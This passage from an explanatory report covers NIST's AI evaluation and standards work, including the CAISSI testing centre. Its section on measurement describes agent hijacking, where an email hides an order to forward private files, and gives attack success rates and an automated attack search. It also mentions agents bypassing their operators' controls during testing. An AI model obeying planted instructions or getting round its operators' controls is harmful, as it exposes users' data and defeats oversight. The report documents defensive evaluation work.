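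Other drafts address how to design and report a test. The NIST AI 800-2 guidelines cover the validity, transparency and reproducibility of automated evaluations, and a companion report covers statistical models for analysing results. In August 2026, NIST released a draft of the TEVV-Athlon (from "test, evaluation, verification and validation"), a four-stage method for building an evaluation around an organisation's own objectives. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts it with one-size-fits-all tests. This tailoring fits the AI RMF, in which trustworthiness depends on the intended use. But if two suppliers of X-ray programs each design their own evaluation, a buyer can't compare the results.

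### Drafts for committees to finish

The "zero drafts" are now part of the route from this research to a standard. For each one, NIST collects suggestions on a subject, writes a preliminary text, revises it after public comment and submits it to a standards body. NIST aims to speed up the work and involve more people.

By March 2026, NIST had published outlines on testing and on the documentation of data sets and models. The first full draft, on public-facing documentation, was open for comment from late July to 16 September, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026).

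Documentation was a sensible place to start, because disclosure doesn't require agreement on thresholds. The draft on testing will be a harder case. A complete text from NIST may save a committee months of drafting, but it won't resolve disagreements among members about how many errors to allow.

Much of the outside help comes through a consortium that NIST set up alongside its AI Safety Institute. MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* reports that on 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, dropping "Safety Institute" from the name. The consortium had more than 280 member organisations, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and its new emphasis was on measurement, innovation and adoption.

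The six task groups, as ExecutiveGov describes them, match the 2019 tasks unevenly:

| Task group | Work | Closest task in the 2019 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Testing zero draft | Tools for checking that a system meets its design requirements and suffices for its use; draft standards | Research and evaluation for sound standards |
| Annotation for risks and validity | A toolkit for assessing risks and impacts through ARIA | Metrics and data sets; research for risk management |
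| Evaluation and measurement methods | A ranking of gaps and open questions in evaluation science | Identifying research needs |
| Bias effects and generative AI limitations | Remedies for misinformation, leaks, flawed reasoning and vulnerabilities, with an intelligence research agency | Research and evaluation for sound standards |
| Documentation cards | Templates describing data sets, models and tests | None directly |
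| Chemical and biological security | Exchange of new measurement methods | Research for risk management |

NIST's change of direction is less complete than the Action Plan suggests. NIST has to remove references to misinformation from the AI RMF, yet the group on bias is looking for ways to reduce misinformation in models that intelligence analysts use. The group is concerned with whether analysts can rely on these models, whereas the administration objected to social agendas. A test for false statements could still serve both purposes.

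It is hard to judge what the consortium achieved before 2026. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST hadn't shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. The task groups now have clearer assignments, and their drafts and toolkits should be easier to find.

### From "safety" to "super intelligence"

The AI Safety Institute began in November 2023, under President Biden. Its stated mission covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), saying that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

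The centre took its third name after the September 2026 order introduced the term "super intelligence". NIST's page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, confirms the name the trade press had been using. The term describes the same systems as before, and Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts consider it more aspirational than accurate.

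The change of focus matters more than the change of name. According to its page, CAISI evaluates capabilities that may threaten national security and concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also assesses foreign systems for security flaws, hidden functions and foreign influence, but its list of tasks does not include individual rights.

The centre is also supposed to be industry's main government contact for testing, and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology abroad. An organisation can both help companies and test their products, as NIST has done for decades. But CAISI needs companies' permission to examine unreleased models, and a harsh assessment could lead them to refuse access.

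Companies have given the centre quite extensive access to their models. In the slides of March 2026, NIST lists agreements with three frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. Agreements of this type let the centre examine models before and after release, and waive the usual terms of service so that the centre can try to break the models' safeguards. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to have their models evaluated before release. ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026) presents this as a change for an administration that had favoured a hands-off approach, and suggests that Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, was a major reason.

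### What the centre measures

The centre has also gone beyond definitions to test for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something that an AI agent will read. For example, a user might ask the agent to summarise an email that contains an order to forward private files. For the test, the centre built a copy of a set of office programs and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files.

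In the first experiments, which the institute described in January 2025, the strongest existing attack hijacked an agent 11% of the time and the strongest new attack 81% of the time. Testing only the older attacks would have made the agent look fairly secure. Repeating attacks 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The rate would have risen to nearly 100% if every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, so some of the attackers' goals must have been much harder to achieve than others.

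The centre has since automated the search for attacks. Its program varies the attacks that work best and tries again, and NIST says the program measures how much effort it takes to exploit each model. This measurement could become a metric for part of "secure and resilient". A standard might require a model to withstand a certain number of search steps, but it would have to specify the search program, since a better one would break the same model in fewer steps.

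Dangerous knowledge is harder to measure because evaluators have to determine what a person can do with the model that they couldn't do otherwise. They call this difference "uplift". On 24 November 2026, the centre released a draft on how to evaluate it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until 22 February.

Suppose 200 volunteers attempt a harmless laboratory task that resembles a dangerous one, and half of them are allowed to use a model. Ten of the 100 people without the model succeed, compared with 18 of the 100 with it. The measured uplift is eight percentage points, but the 95% range runs from about −2 to 18 points, so the model might not help or might nearly triple the success rate. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the range would narrow to 5 to 11 points, but few laboratories could recruit 2,000 suitable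 volunteers.

Agents that act in the real world are a further problem. According to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, computer scientist Sayash Kapoor pointed out that older methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked a flight, and missed errors along the way. An agent could book the right flight after sending the passenger's passport number to the wrong company. NIST and two security agencies have published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent bypasses its operator's controls during training or testing. This process guidance covers preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, but doesn't set an acceptable rate of incidents.

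A good argument for the centre's focus is that few private laboratories can draw on the same expertise. The centre chairs a task force that includes the National Security Agency and the departments responsible for nuclear weapons and defence, and some of what they know is secret. A university can measure whether a hiring program treats women differently, but it probably can't check an answer about a chemical weapon.

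The narrower focus leaves most of the seven characteristics to others. The centre's tests cover security, parts of safety, and part of validity through its evaluations of general capabilities. Explainability, privacy, accountability and fairness mostly fall to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which still aims to change how people measure trustworthiness. NIST's renamed topic page promises tools for "trustworthy and responsible super intelligence technologies". The broader list has therefore survived, but in a part of NIST that gets less political attention than the centre.

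### Ten million dollars and no permanent head

CAISI's page does not give its budget or staff numbers. The Associated Press put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to 24-ore's *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë*. Congress had authorised more than nine times that amount for all of NIST's work on AI standards in fiscal year 2025.

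The centre also had three leaders in 2026. The government hired and dismissed a director within days in April, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST then took over temporarily. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports on the safety of AI systems. It was evidently still publishing guidance, because the draft on uplift came out in November.

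Control of CAISSI has been moving towards the White House. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would answer to the president's science and cybersecurity advisers. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The agency called the centre an independent division of the Commerce Department, although NIST still hosts its page and publishes its drafts.

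Critics quoted in the same coverage fear that officials could alter or soften findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists stressed the need for nonpartisan experts. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both groups could be right, since an office can gain influence over a model's release and lose the freedom to publish its findings. For standards, publication matters more than influence, because a committee can't adopt a test method it hasn't seen.

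In June 2026, the House science committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish the centre in law and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).
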